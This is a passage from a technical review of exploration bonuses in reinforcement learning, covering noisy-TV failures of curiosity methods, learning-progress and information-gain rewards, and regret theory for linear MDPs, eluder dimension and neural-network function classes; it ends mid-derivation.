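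The slowdown affected agents that predicted random features and agents that predicted inverse-dynamics features. ICM, which uses inverse-dynamics features, had coped with white noise over 40 per cent of its view, but that noise was unrelated to the agent's actions. An inverse model's features retain information that helps identify the agent's action. Because a change of channel helps identify that action, the features include the television.

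In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an emulator that randomly repeats actions had the same effect as a noisy television. When Burda and colleagues replaced RND's prediction task with forward dynamics, the score fell from 8,152 to 400, and the trained agent moved back and forth between two rooms. Near a doorway, the agent cannot know whether its next step will leave it in the same room or, if the emulator repeats the step, carry it into the next. If the chance of a repeat is 1/4, even the best possible prediction has an average squared error of 3/16 of the squared distance between the two screens' features, however often the agent crosses.

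PPO does far better in that game without a bonus. In *Private Eye*, forward dynamics also did worse than PPO alone, scoring 33, less than a third of PPO's score. In *Venture*, however, forward dynamics scored 1,712, almost as much as RND, while PPO alone scored nothing. How much the bonus hurts depends on whether the game has a place where the agent can keep producing observations it fails to predict.

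### A target without randomness

RND avoids the doorway trap because its target depends only on the observation, so once both rooms are familiar, the error is low whichever one the agent lands in. However, *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) notes that if noise such as static is diffuse enough, the predictor may never learn the random function well, and the agent can still get stuck.

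*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, April 2026) shows how much this depends on what the predictor sees, using a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell displays a pattern of 200 black-or-white pixels, which is fixed in one half of the grid and random on every visit in the other. The agent starts at the edge of the random half and trains a model to predict the pattern in each cell. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel, halfway between black and white, has an error of $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5 = 7.07$.

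| Bonus | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, given the pattern | 6.84 |
| Visit count of the cell | 5.59 |
| Learning progress over one update | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| RND, given the cell's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

Random network distillation (RND) fails almost completely when its input includes the patterns and does slightly better than random actions when its input is only the position. To restrict the input this way, the designer has to know beforehand which part of the observation is noise.

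Visit counts did surprisingly poorly, given that an agent's position in this grid involves no randomness. Bhaskara and Wang say that counts spread the agent's visits over all cells, including those with nothing to learn. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the random agent spent more than half of its last 5,000 steps in the static and still ended with less than half the error of the count-based agent.

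A noisy television can distract a novelty-seeking agent without greatly reducing its success rate. In a maze test in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), PPO with RND spent two to four times as much of each episode in the television's room as an agent that learns only to reach a given goal. But adding the television cut the success rate by about 11 per cent for PPO with RND, compared with 8 per cent for the other agent.

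### Paying for improvement

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 1991 that an agent should be rewarded for learning progress, meaning the fall in its model's error, rather than for the error itself. Training can't lower the error on random static, so the agent should get no reward for observing it.

Much depends on how the agent measures the fall in prediction error. The simplest way is to take the error on a transition, train on that transition once, and subtract the new error. But some of this fall comes from memorising the transition. If the model is a table and each update moves an entry 1 per cent of the way towards the latest outcome, the error falls by 1 per cent at every visit, even on static. The bonus is then always 1 per cent of the prediction error, so static with an error of 7.07 gives a bonus of 0.07 forever. Neural networks do not update so regularly, and one-step progress did far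 better than prediction error in the grid, but it still did worse than random actions. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in estimating progress from a single sample.

Their own bonus starts from the model's total improvement on everything the agent has visited. If the error on some transition is 5 when the agent visits it, and later training lowers it to 3, then 2, then 1, the improvements of 2, 1 and 1 add up to 4, the first error minus the last. The bonus for a visit is therefore the current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. That final error isn't known in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. Estimating how hard something is to predict is easier than predicting it, and the critic's estimate was within 5 per cent of the true noise level on the static cells after 400 steps. Over the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71 per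 cent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random actions.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes an agent called AMA, which also predicts the variance of each outcome and subtracts it from the prediction error. In small grid worlds where one action filled about half the observation with random values, an agent rewarded for prediction error alone visited far fewer states than it did without the noise, while AMA was hardly affected.

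*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) compares successive versions of the agent's predictive model. A network learns to predict the previous version's expected error, and the bonus is this prediction minus the current version's error on a new observation, both on a logarithmic scale. The agent has not yet trained on that observation, so memorisation does not count as progress. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent began to score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation (RND) needed at least 40 million.

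### Disagreement, and what it costs

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta train an ensemble of five forward models from different starting weights, each on its own random sample of the agent's experience, and use the variance of the five predictions as the bonus. The bonus is high in unfamiliar places, where the models disagree, and falls on static as they all learn to predict the average.

If a pixel is 1 or 0 with equal probability, each model predicts roughly the average it has seen. After *n* frames, the variance between the models' predictions is about $1/(4n)$. After 100 frames it is 0.0025, while the squared prediction error is still 0.25. A bonus based on this variance also does not depend on the next observation, so the agent can compute it without taking the action and can improve its policy by following the bonus's gradient directly.

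In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.5 million parameters, against 2.65 million for a single dynamics model. At least some of this overhead is avoidable, since *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) reports little extra computation for an ensemble of lightweight models that each predict one step ahead. Jarrett and colleagues raise a more serious concern, that the members of an ensemble often settle on the same outputs too early, so the bonus disappears while there is still something to learn.

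Hou and colleagues compared several of these methods on a version of the car-on-a-hill task with an extra action. Whenever the agent took it, the car's true state froze and the agent saw random numbers. The table gives the share of the state space that agents visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise (%) | With noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5 | 67.0 |
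| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Error minus predicted variance (AMA) | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

The ensemble lost a third of its coverage under noise. Its members agree on the average in the long run, but they disagree strongly at first, and the agent has to observe a lot of noise before that disagreement shrinks. Coverage with inverse-dynamics features collapsed, as expected when the agent itself switches on the noise. Learning progress lost the least coverage, but its lead over the ensemble under noise was smaller than the spread between its own runs (67.0 ± 14.6), and without noise it was well behind.

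### Explaining the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues start from a bet on a hidden die. A player bets on six and loses. The player could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed one to five, which explains it. Someone who did not know the rules could not make this inference, so understanding can be tested by whether the outcome makes sense in hindsight.

One network is trained to look at a completed transition and summarise its unpredictable part in a vector *z*. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the previous state, the action and *z*, and its error goes into the exploration bonus. If the agent is watching television static, *z* can carry the static itself, so the reconstruction is perfect and the bonus vanishes.

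If *z* copies the whole outcome, the reconstruction is perfect everywhere and the agent gets no exploration bonus. A second term therefore penalises any information that *z* shares with the previous state and the action. This penalty has to be balanced against the reconstruction term, because too weak a penalty hides real novelty and too strong a one lets noise back into the bonus. Jarrett and colleagues added the method to BYOL-Explore, an agent whose bonus is its error in predicting its own learned features of future observations. The combined agent, BYOL-Hindsight, explored *Montezuma's Revenge* better than any earlier agent when the emulator repeated actions, and matched BYOL-Explore when the emulator did not.

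### The alarm and the display

All these remedies try to stop randomness from inflating the bonus. In October 2026 Viteri and colleagues raised a more basic question. Suppose an agent maximises its bonus perfectly. Has it then gathered the best evidence it could have? They answer with a machine that has an alarm and a display:

1. The alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or it will never ring. The agent does not know which.
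2. The agent's first button press is irreversible. If it inspects, its first observation tells it whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display stays off from then on. If it plays, the display stays on, and the first observation is random and says nothing about the alarm.
3. After that, the agent alternately observes the display and the alarm. A display that is on shows a digit that depends on the button the agent has just pressed, in a colour that depends on a coin toss. The agent knows this rule from the start. A display that is off always gives 0.
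4. Each alarm observation shows whether the alarm is ringing at that moment, in either mode.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the history one collects is enough to simulate the history the other would have collected. The simulation may use randomness, and the first policy may collect data for longer. A single procedure must produce histories with the right probabilities in every possible world, without information about which world is real other than the collected history. One policy dominates another if its histories can be used to simulate the other's as accurately as one likes and the reverse is impossible.

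An agent that inspects can simulate a player's history by copying its own alarm observations, tossing coins for the colours and filling in the digits from the known rule. A player cannot simulate the result of the inspection, because after any finite silence the alarm may still ring later or may never ring. It can only guess, and the guess is wrong half the time in at least one of those worlds. If a policy inspects with probability *s*, its error is exactly $(1-s)/2$, however long it watches.

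### Why counts and surprise choose to play

The machine has only four observations, numbered 0 to 3, each encoding a digit and a colour. The count bonus for the *k*th sighting of an observation is $1/\sqrt k$, so the bonuses from *n* sightings of it total between $2\sqrt{n+1}-2$ and $2\sqrt n$.

An agent that inspects sees 0 in all but at most two observations, the answer at the start and the alarm if it rings, so its total bonus over *H* steps is at most $2\sqrt H + 2$. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the button for the larger digit sees 2 or 3 on the display and mostly 0 from the alarm. Because its observations are split between at least two labels, its total bonus is at least $2\sqrt{2H-4}-4$. These bounds are 18.0 and 18.3 for $H=64$, and 65 and 85 for $H=1{,}000$. Every policy that maximises the count bonus over 64 steps or more therefore skips the inspection. I chose 64 to make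 the proof convenient, and the true threshold may be lower.

Better features or a better density model would not change this, because the agent already counts the four recurring observations exactly and has nothing to generalise. The bonus for each observation fades as it should, but it fades more slowly when the agent divides its time among more of them. Removing the horizon does not help either, because every policy's total bonus is then infinite and its average bonus per step is zero, so the bonus no longer distinguishes between policies.

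Rewarding surprise gives the same result. At the start, both choices give an average reward of two bits. After that, a display that is on gives one bit for the colour each time, while one that is off gives none. The player also gets at least as much reward from the alarm observations, because it has not heard the answer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the colours alone are worth about 50 bits. Viteri and colleagues proved that the optimal policy plays for every discount factor below 1. Empowerment, a reward for having influence over future observations, also makes the agent play, because the display responds to its buttons.

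### When information gain succeeds

Information gain rewards changes in the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, so the coloured digits give no reward. Viteri and colleagues give the agent prior beliefs in which the alarm never rings with probability one half, and each longer delay before it rings is half as likely as the previous one. Inspecting gives one bit of information immediately. Every policy that maximises information gain over a finite horizon, or with a discount factor below 1, inspects.

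Over unlimited time without discounting, however, the preference disappears. Every policy earns two bits, because a player who just watches the alarm eventually becomes almost certain as well. After ten silent checks, the player puts the chance of a later ring at about one in a thousand. The criterion is therefore open to objection, since an agent that trusts its prior has lost very little by playing. The error of one half arises only because Viteri and colleagues require reliability in every world, including those with very late alarms.

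Other rewards for changing one's mind can fail where information gain succeeds. In a second example there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four hidden bits. One choice reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. These are the undiscounted totals:

| Reward for a change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
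| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (sum of squared changes) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger (sum of squared changes in square roots) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

Information gain adds up to the total fall in uncertainty, regardless of the steps the agent takes. The sum of absolute changes in the agent's beliefs gives a reward of 1 each time the agent halves the list of candidate worlds, so it favours learning in several steps rather than all at once, even if the agent learns less overall.

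Viteri and colleagues proved that undiscounted information gain always gives a higher score to a policy that explores strictly better, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent's prior gives each one some probability. The proof does not cover the alarm, which has infinitely many worlds, and it does not make information gain easier to compute for a large neural network.

Learning progress also calls for caution, because a related objective, compression progress, can fail to favour informative observations. Compression progress, which also goes back to Schmidhuber, rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of past data. Suppose that one button reveals a fact about the world, another reveals a coin toss that then repeats forever, and the compressor does not know which button is which. Both observations are equally compressible. For any fixed compressor of the ideal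 kind that Viteri and colleagues analyse, the buttons can be wired so that at least one optimal policy presses the uninformative one. This argument no longer applies if the compressor knows the wiring.

### How far the objection reaches

These results are about policies that maximise a reward exactly, not about training. An agent in training tries many things before it settles on a policy, and may have inspected the machine along the way. The alarm also depends on a choice that the agent cannot reverse. In an Atari game, the agent starts again thousands of times, so an early preference for the display would slow it down but not stop it from finding the answer.

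Viteri and colleagues propose a score that lists possible experiments and subtracts a weighted sum of the errors made in faking each one. The score rises with every strict improvement in exploration, for any set of worlds. But it can't be computed in general, because they construct two simple, deterministic worlds in which no algorithm can evaluate the score of every computable policy to arbitrary precision. A perfect score is also sometimes impossible. For example, if a machine has two hidden bits and lets the agent read only one, no policy can fake both readings.

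They tested finite versions of the idea on 22 sets of four or eight worlds, choosing policies for three steps and judging them by how well the histories they produced could be used to simulate any four-step experiment. Minimising the average simulation error beat the Brier reward in 18 sets, tied in two and lost in two. Their earlier benchmark, with 16 target experiments, produced no wins over the Brier reward.

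## What can be proved about exploration without tables?

For agents that observe images, a useful guarantee has to depend on something smaller than the number of states, and the simplest candidate is the number of features. Suppose a fixed rule maps every state-action pair to a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers, and every value the agent needs is a weighted sum of those numbers. The agent then has only $d$ weights to learn, however many states there are.

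### The elliptical bonus

Each visit gives the agent information about one combination of the weights. To track which combinations the data have covered, the agent keeps the matrix

$$L = \lambda I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over past visits, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive constant, often 1, that keeps $L$ invertible. The elliptical bonus for a feature vector $\phi$ is $\beta$ times

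$$\sqrt{\phi^\top L^{-1}\phi}.$$

A table is the special case in which each state-action pair has a one-hot feature vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Then $L$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda+N(s,a)$, and the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)+\lambda}$, which is nearly the $N(s,a)^{-1/2}$ bonus of MBIE-EB.

With other features, the bonus also covers pairs that the agent has never tried. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the agent has made nine visits, all to pairs with features (1, 0). Then $L$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. The last column of the table gives one over the squared bonus, which acts as a generalised visit count.

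| Features | Visits | Bonus (before $\beta$) | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 | 0.32 | 10 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The vector (0.8, 0.6) is new, but it points partly in a direction the agent has explored, so its bonus lies between the other two. Vectors with the same bonus form an ellipse, hence the name.

The generalisation is only as good as the assumption that values are weighted sums of the features. The agent in the earlier example held a key for 50 steps and stood by a locked door for another 50, but never did both at once. With one feature for the key and one for the door, the pair (1, 1) gets an effective count of 25.5. The agent should treat this combination as new, because the door opens only with the key. It would have little left to learn only if the value of having both were the sum of the two separate values.

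The same generalisation helps with television static. If each frame has 200 pixels, each randomly $+1/\sqrt{200}$ or $-1/\sqrt{200}$, then after $n$ frames $L$ is close to $(1+n/200)I$, and the bonus for the next frame is about $1/\sqrt{1+n/200}$. The bonus starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after 20,000 frames, even though no frame ever repeats.

### Regret

Theorists usually judge an exploring agent by its regret, the total reward it loses because it did not know the best policy from the start. If $V^*$ is the best achievable expected total in an episode and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the expected total of the policy the agent follows in episode $k$, then

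$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^*-V^{\pi_k}\bigr).$$

When regret grows as $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$.

Strehl and Littman bounded a different quantity, sample complexity, which is the number of steps at which the policy falls short of the optimal one by more than a chosen margin. Neither bound implies the other, as Ma and Lee (2025) point out in *EUBRL*. An agent that loses 0.1 in each of 100 episodes has the same regret as one that loses 1 in each of ten, but with a margin of 0.5, the first never exceeds the margin and the second exceeds it ten times.

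For tables, the theory has improved enormously since 2008. Ma and Lee's agent does not add a bonus to the estimated reward. It takes a weighted average of the two, with most of the weight on the uncertainty at first and most on the reward later, so early reward estimates based on little data do not mislead it. Their bound on the number of bad steps is roughly

$$\frac{|S||A|}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}+\frac{|S|^2|A|}{\epsilon(1-\gamma)^2},$$

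where $\epsilon$ is the margin. With 400 states, two actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and a margin of 0.1, this is about $2\times10^9$ steps, where Strehl and Littman's bound was about $2\times10^{16}$. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. The new bound matches the best possible one for small margins, which also means that nobody can remove the number of states from it without assuming more about the environment.

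### Linear environments

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, make such an assumption. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. In a linear MDP with episodes of $H$ steps, both the rewards and the transition probabilities at each step $h$ are linear in known features:

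$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The agent knows $\phi$ but not $\theta_h$ or $\mu_h$. The assumption is easiest to picture when the entries of $\phi$ are nonnegative and sum to one. Then there are $d$ hidden sources, each with its own distribution over next states, and after an action the next state comes from source $i$ with probability $\phi_i$. There can be infinitely many states.

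So every policy has a linear value function. For any values $V$ of the next states, the expected total reward from $(s,a)$ is $\phi(s,a)^\top\bigl(\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')\bigr)$, and the vector in brackets does not depend on $s$ or $a$.

Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, stands for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds. Before each episode, it works backwards from the last step to the first:

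1. Compute $L_h$ from the features of all past visits at step $h$.
2. Fit weights $w_h$ by least squares, so that $\phi^\top w_h$ predicts the reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state.
3. Set $Q_h(s,a)=\min\bigl\{\phi^\top w_h+\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top L_h^{-1}\phi},\;H\bigr\}$.

It then takes the action with the highest $Q_h$ at every step. MBIE-EB also passes bonuses back from later states, but it uses averages from a table instead of the regression.

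With rewards between 0 and 1, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta$ proportional to $dH$ (times a logarithmic factor), Jin and colleagues proved that the regret over $T=KH$ steps is, with high probability, at most about

$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T}.$$

The number of states and the number of actions do not appear.

The bound is still poor as a forecast. For ten features and episodes of 20 steps, it guarantees an average loss of at most 1 per episode, out of a possible 20, only after about 160 million episodes. It does establish that the number of episodes needed to explore can be polynomial in the number of features.

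### Why the proof works

As with MBIE-EB, a large enough $\beta$ keeps the computed $Q$ at or above the true optimal value everywhere. The loss in an episode is therefore at most the gap between the value the agent computed for its policy and that policy's true value. That gap comes from the bonuses along the path the agent takes, plus chance fluctuations that average out, so uncertainty about states the agent does not visit does not add to the loss.

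The remaining step is to show that the agent cannot keep collecting large bonuses. Each visit with a bonus of $b$ (before scaling by $\beta$) multiplies the determinant of $L$ by $1+b^2$. In the example above, the determinant is 10. A visit to (0, 1), where $b=1$, raises it to 20, while a visit to (0.8, 0.6), where $b^2=0.424$, raises it to 14.24. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and $\lambda=1$, the determinant cannot exceed $(1+K/d)^d$ after $K$ visits. With two features and 1,000 visits, that limit is about 251,000. Each visit with a bonus of 0.5 or more multiplies the determinant by at least 1.25, and 56 such visits would exceed the limit. So at most 55 of the 1,000 visits can have a bonus that large, whatever the agent does and however many states there are.

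In general, the bonuses at one step of the episode add up to at most about $\sqrt{dK}$, ignoring logarithms. Multiplying by the $H$ steps and by $\beta\approx dH$ gives the theorem's bound of $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$.

The hard part is showing that $\beta\approx dH$ is large enough. The regression in step 2 predicts next-state values that the agent computed from the same data, so the usual statistics for independent samples do not apply. Jin and colleagues instead proved that the errors are small for every value function the algorithm could produce. These functions all have the same form, set by one weight vector, one matrix and $\beta$, so the set of them is small enough for the proof to work. The agent never has to learn the transition probabilities, which could take unlimited data when there are infinitely many states.

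### How tight, and how fragile

*LSVI-UCB++*, from *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), refines LSVI-UCB by estimating how variable each outcome is and giving noisier data less weight in the regression. Its regret is about $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which matches the lower bound for any algorithm on linear MDPs up to logarithms. For ten features and 20 steps, this reduces the 160 million episodes above to 800,000.

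*Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that the regret of the original LSVI-UCB grows only with the logarithm of $T$ if, in every state, the best action beats every worse action by at least a fixed gap. Once the errors in its value estimates are smaller than the gap, the agent stops choosing worse actions. The bound is about $d^3H^5/\text{gap}$ times the logarithm, while the proven minimum is only about $dH/\text{gap}$, so much of the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may come from the analysis.

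The weak point is the linear assumption. If the true rewards and transition probabilities are only within $\zeta$ of linear ones, Jin and colleagues' bound gains a term of about $\zeta dHT$. This term grows in proportion to the time $T$, so more data do not reduce the loss it allows per episode. With ten features, 20 steps and $\zeta=0.001$, that loss is about 4 out of a possible 20. There is no guarantee that $\zeta$ is that small when the features come from a neural network.

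Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of linear transitions could be strong in practice. Their proof needs the expected next value to be linear only for the value functions the algorithm can produce. But they show that, under mild conditions, if a Bellman update keeps every linear function linear under every policy, the transitions must be linear.

### Beyond linear functions

For a general class of functions, no matrix $L$ measures what the agent has covered. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) proposes a replacement called the eluder dimension. The paper explains it with a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters but must tell them something new each time. The eluder dimension is the number of statements she can make before they work out her position.

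Formally, an action $a$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on earlier actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if any two functions $f$ and $f'$ in the class that satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(f(a_i)-f'(a_i)\bigr)^2}\le\epsilon$$

also differ by at most $\epsilon$ at $a$. Otherwise $a$ is independent, meaning that two functions can agree about the past and still disagree about $a$. The $\epsilon$-eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of the ones before it, at some common scale of at least $\epsilon$.

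For example, suppose exactly one of $n$ buttons gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. Each press of a losing button rules out only that button, so the sequence can include every button but the last, whose reward is then known, and the eluder dimension is $n-1$. Predicting the reward of a randomly chosen button is easier, because always predicting 0 is wrong only once in $n$. The standard measure of difficulty for prediction, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is 1 for this class. But always predicting 0, however accurate on average, doesn't help an agent find the winning button.

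Russo and Van Roy used the eluder dimension to generalise the determinant argument. This dimension is about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ for linear functions of $d$ features, and at most the number of state-action pairs for a finite table. At each step, their agent keeps the set of functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. The width at an action is the largest difference between the values these functions give it. The number of times the agent can choose an action whose width exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most $(4\beta/\epsilon^2+1)$ times the eluder dimension, where $\beta$ now sets how loosely a function in the set may fit the data. For problems with one-step episodes, this gives a regret of about $\sqrt{d_E\log(N_F)\,T}$, where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension and $N_F$ is roughly the number of distinguishable functions in the class.

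*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) extended the idea to longer episodes. Its algorithm resembles LSVI-UCB, but it fits any class of functions by least squares and bases its bonus on the width. The regret grows as $\sqrt T$, multiplied by a polynomial in $H$ and the complexity of the class. The proof requires the class to contain the reward plus the expected value of $V$, for every function $V$ of the next state.

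*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) weakened this requirement to realizability, meaning that the class contains the optimal value function, and completeness, meaning that the Bellman update of any function in the class is also in the class. Its complexity measure applies the eluder dimension to Bellman errors, the differences between a function and its Bellman update, averaged over the states that a policy visits. This measure is small for every problem in which the ordinary eluder dimension is small, and for some others.

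The GOLF algorithm keeps every candidate value function that is nearly consistent with the data and follows the one that predicts the highest return from the starting state, so it needs no bonus at each state. Its regret matches the best known for linear classes, but searching the set of candidates can be very hard in practice. Completeness also makes the class hard to choose. A larger class is more likely to contain the optimal value function, but it must also contain the Bellman update of every function added to it.

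### Neural networks

Wang and colleagues suggested that their theory helps explain why practical algorithms work, since an expressive network approximately meets their condition. However, the bound is useful only if the eluder dimension is moderate, which is not the case for neural networks.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network with a single unit, a ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. The action $a$ and the unknown parameter $\theta$ are vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and the reward is

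$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^\top a-0.9).$$

The reward is zero unless the action lies within 26 degrees of $\theta$. This region covers 5 per cent of the sphere of possible actions in three dimensions, but only about one part in 70 million in 20 dimensions. An action with zero reward rules out only the values of $\theta$ within 26 degrees of it, which is the same share of the sphere. The problem is therefore like the row of buttons, with at least about 70 million buttons.

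Dong and colleagues proved that the eluder dimension of such networks is at least of order $\epsilon^{-(d-1)}$, and that any algorithm needs at least about $\epsilon^{-(d-2)}$ samples in the worst case. The second result is stronger because it shows that the problem itself is hard, whereas a large eluder dimension could just reflect a weakness in that measure.

A third result shows that how long an optimistic agent must explore depends on which rewards it considers possible, even when the true reward is simple. Suppose the reward is $\theta^\top a$. An agent that assumed a linear reward could learn it exactly from $d$ noiseless tries, but an optimistic agent that allows for any two-layer network of width $d$ needs exponentially many. Such a network can represent the linear reward plus a narrow peak somewhere, and each optimistic action rules out only one position for the peak.

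The paper's algorithm, ViOlin, drops optimism and aims only for a local maximum, an action that no small change would improve. The number of samples it needs depends on the complexity of the function class, not on the number of action dimensions. But in the 26-degree problem, almost every action has a reward of zero, as do the actions near it, so it already counts as a local maximum.

The eluder dimension can also be large for a class that is easy to learn. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the eluder dimension is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron, but that a different algorithm does better for the class the book considers. That class must differ from the one Dong and colleagues study, because their lower bound applies to every algorithm.

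### Measuring complexity near the truth

Even a milder nonlinearity can make the bounds large. In a logistic model, the probability of success is a sigmoid function of a weighted sum between $-S$ and $S$. Russo and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension contains the factor $r^2$, where $r$ is the ratio of the sigmoid's steepest slope to its shallowest over that range. For $S=5$, $r$ is about 38 and $r^2$ about 1,400, and both grow exponentially with $S$.

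Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) proved in *Eluder dimension* that the eluder dimension unavoidably grows exponentially with $S$. The exponent in their lower bound is at most $S/4300$, so it becomes noticeable only when $S$ is in the thousands. The result matters for problems such as choosing adverts, where even the best advert gets few clicks. Outcomes then vary little, so an agent should lose less, and ideally the regret bound would shrink with the success rate of the best action. An exponentially large eluder dimension in the bound cancels that benefit.

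Bakhtiari and colleagues address this by computing the dimension only over functions that are already close to the truth. Within a small enough neighbourhood, the localised dimension of a logistic model is about $d$ times a logarithm, with no exponential factor. The exponential factor appears only in a one-off term for reaching the neighbourhood, which barely grows with time. They extended the method to GOLF, for tasks with a bounded total reward or cost per episode. The approach does not solve the 26-degree problem, where the whole difficulty is finding the neighbourhood.

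### When only the optimal value function is linear

A linear MDP requires every policy to have a linear value function. The example of a tree shows why it isn't enough for only the best policy to have one, even though the agent only needs to learn that policy.

Suppose an episode consists of $H$ choices between left and right, and only one of the $2^H$ complete paths pays 1. The optimal value is 1 for each choice along that path and 0 for every other choice. Suppose also that each choice has its own random vector with entries $\pm1/\sqrt d$. These vectors have length 1, and when $d$ is large, any two are almost perpendicular. If the weights at each step are the correct choice's vector, the weighted sum is exactly 1 for that choice and close to 0 for all others at that step, so the optimal value function is almost linear in these vectors.

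For $H=50$, about 14,000 features are enough to keep every error below 0.1. But each episode tests only one path, so any agent needs more than $5\times10^{14}$ episodes on average to find the reward. The number of features grows in proportion to $H$, while the number of episodes grows as $2^H$. Accurate features don't help the agent find the reward here because it learns nothing about one path by visiting another.

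Even without these small errors, exponentially many samples can be necessary. Weisz and colleagues showed this in 2020 for problems with an exactly linear optimal value function and very many actions, a result cited by Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi. Guarantees therefore need both a good representation of values and an assumption about how the environment moves between states, such as completeness or linear transitions.

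### Paying for information

Optimistic agents can also ignore actions that give useful information but no reward, a flaw that no complexity measure for optimism can reveal. Suppose one of 100 buttons pays 1, and an extra button is known to pay nothing but displays the winner's number. An optimistic agent never presses the extra button because it pays nothing, so it needs about 50 presses on average to find the winner, instead of the two it would need if it pressed the extra button first.

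The decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes such information into account. Let $\hat M$ be the agent's current estimate of the environment. The agent chooses a distribution $p$ over policies to minimise

$$\max_M\;\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Bigl[f_M(\pi_M)-f_M(\pi)-c\,D^2\bigl(M(\pi),\hat M(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $M$ ranges over the environments that the agent considers possible, $f_M(\pi)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in $M$, and $\pi_M$ is the best policy there. The first two terms are the regret. The last subtracts credit for policies whose observations would expose $\hat M$ as wrong, with $D^2$ measuring how different the observations are and $c$ setting the exchange rate. The extra button earns a large credit, so an agent that minimises this quantity may press it. The coefficient yields lower bounds on regret as well as upper ones,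 while the eluder dimension yields only upper ones. Solving the minimisation for a large neural network is a separate problem.

### Did pseudo-counts get a guarantee?

Bellemare and colleagues connected density models to counts in 2016 but left open whether a generalised count could come with guarantees like those for tables. Such guarantees now exist for the effective count in the elliptical bonus, which extends to state-action pairs the agent has never visited. LSVI-UCB, which uses this bonus, has a regret bound provided the features are fixed in advance and the environment is linear in them.

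The guarantees for density models are weaker. Ali Taïga and colleagues bound the error of a pseudo-count, but their bounds depend on how closely the model tracks a frequency table, and no figures for this closeness are available for CTS or PixelCNN on Atari frames.

When the coin-flip network is linear, its expected squared output equals the square of the elliptical bonus with $\lambda=0$. RND's error has a similar interpretation in the infinite-width limit. Neither result covers a network whose features change during training.

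### Elliptical bonuses for deep networks

Computing the elliptical bonus exactly means storing and inverting a $d\times d$ matrix, which takes a lot of memory and computation for wide networks. Ash and colleagues avoided this in 2022 with anti-concentrated confidence bonuses. They train an ensemble of linear regressions to predict random noise from the policy network's features, and use the largest absolute prediction as the bonus.

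The method works because random errors are largest in the directions with the least data. Suppose a regression fits labels that are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, and instead of shrinking its weights towards zero, it shrinks them towards random starting values with variance $1/\lambda$. Its prediction at $\phi$ then has mean zero and variance

$$\phi^\top L^{-1}\bigl(\lambda I+\textstyle\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top\bigr)L^{-1}\phi=\phi^\top L^{-1}\phi,$$

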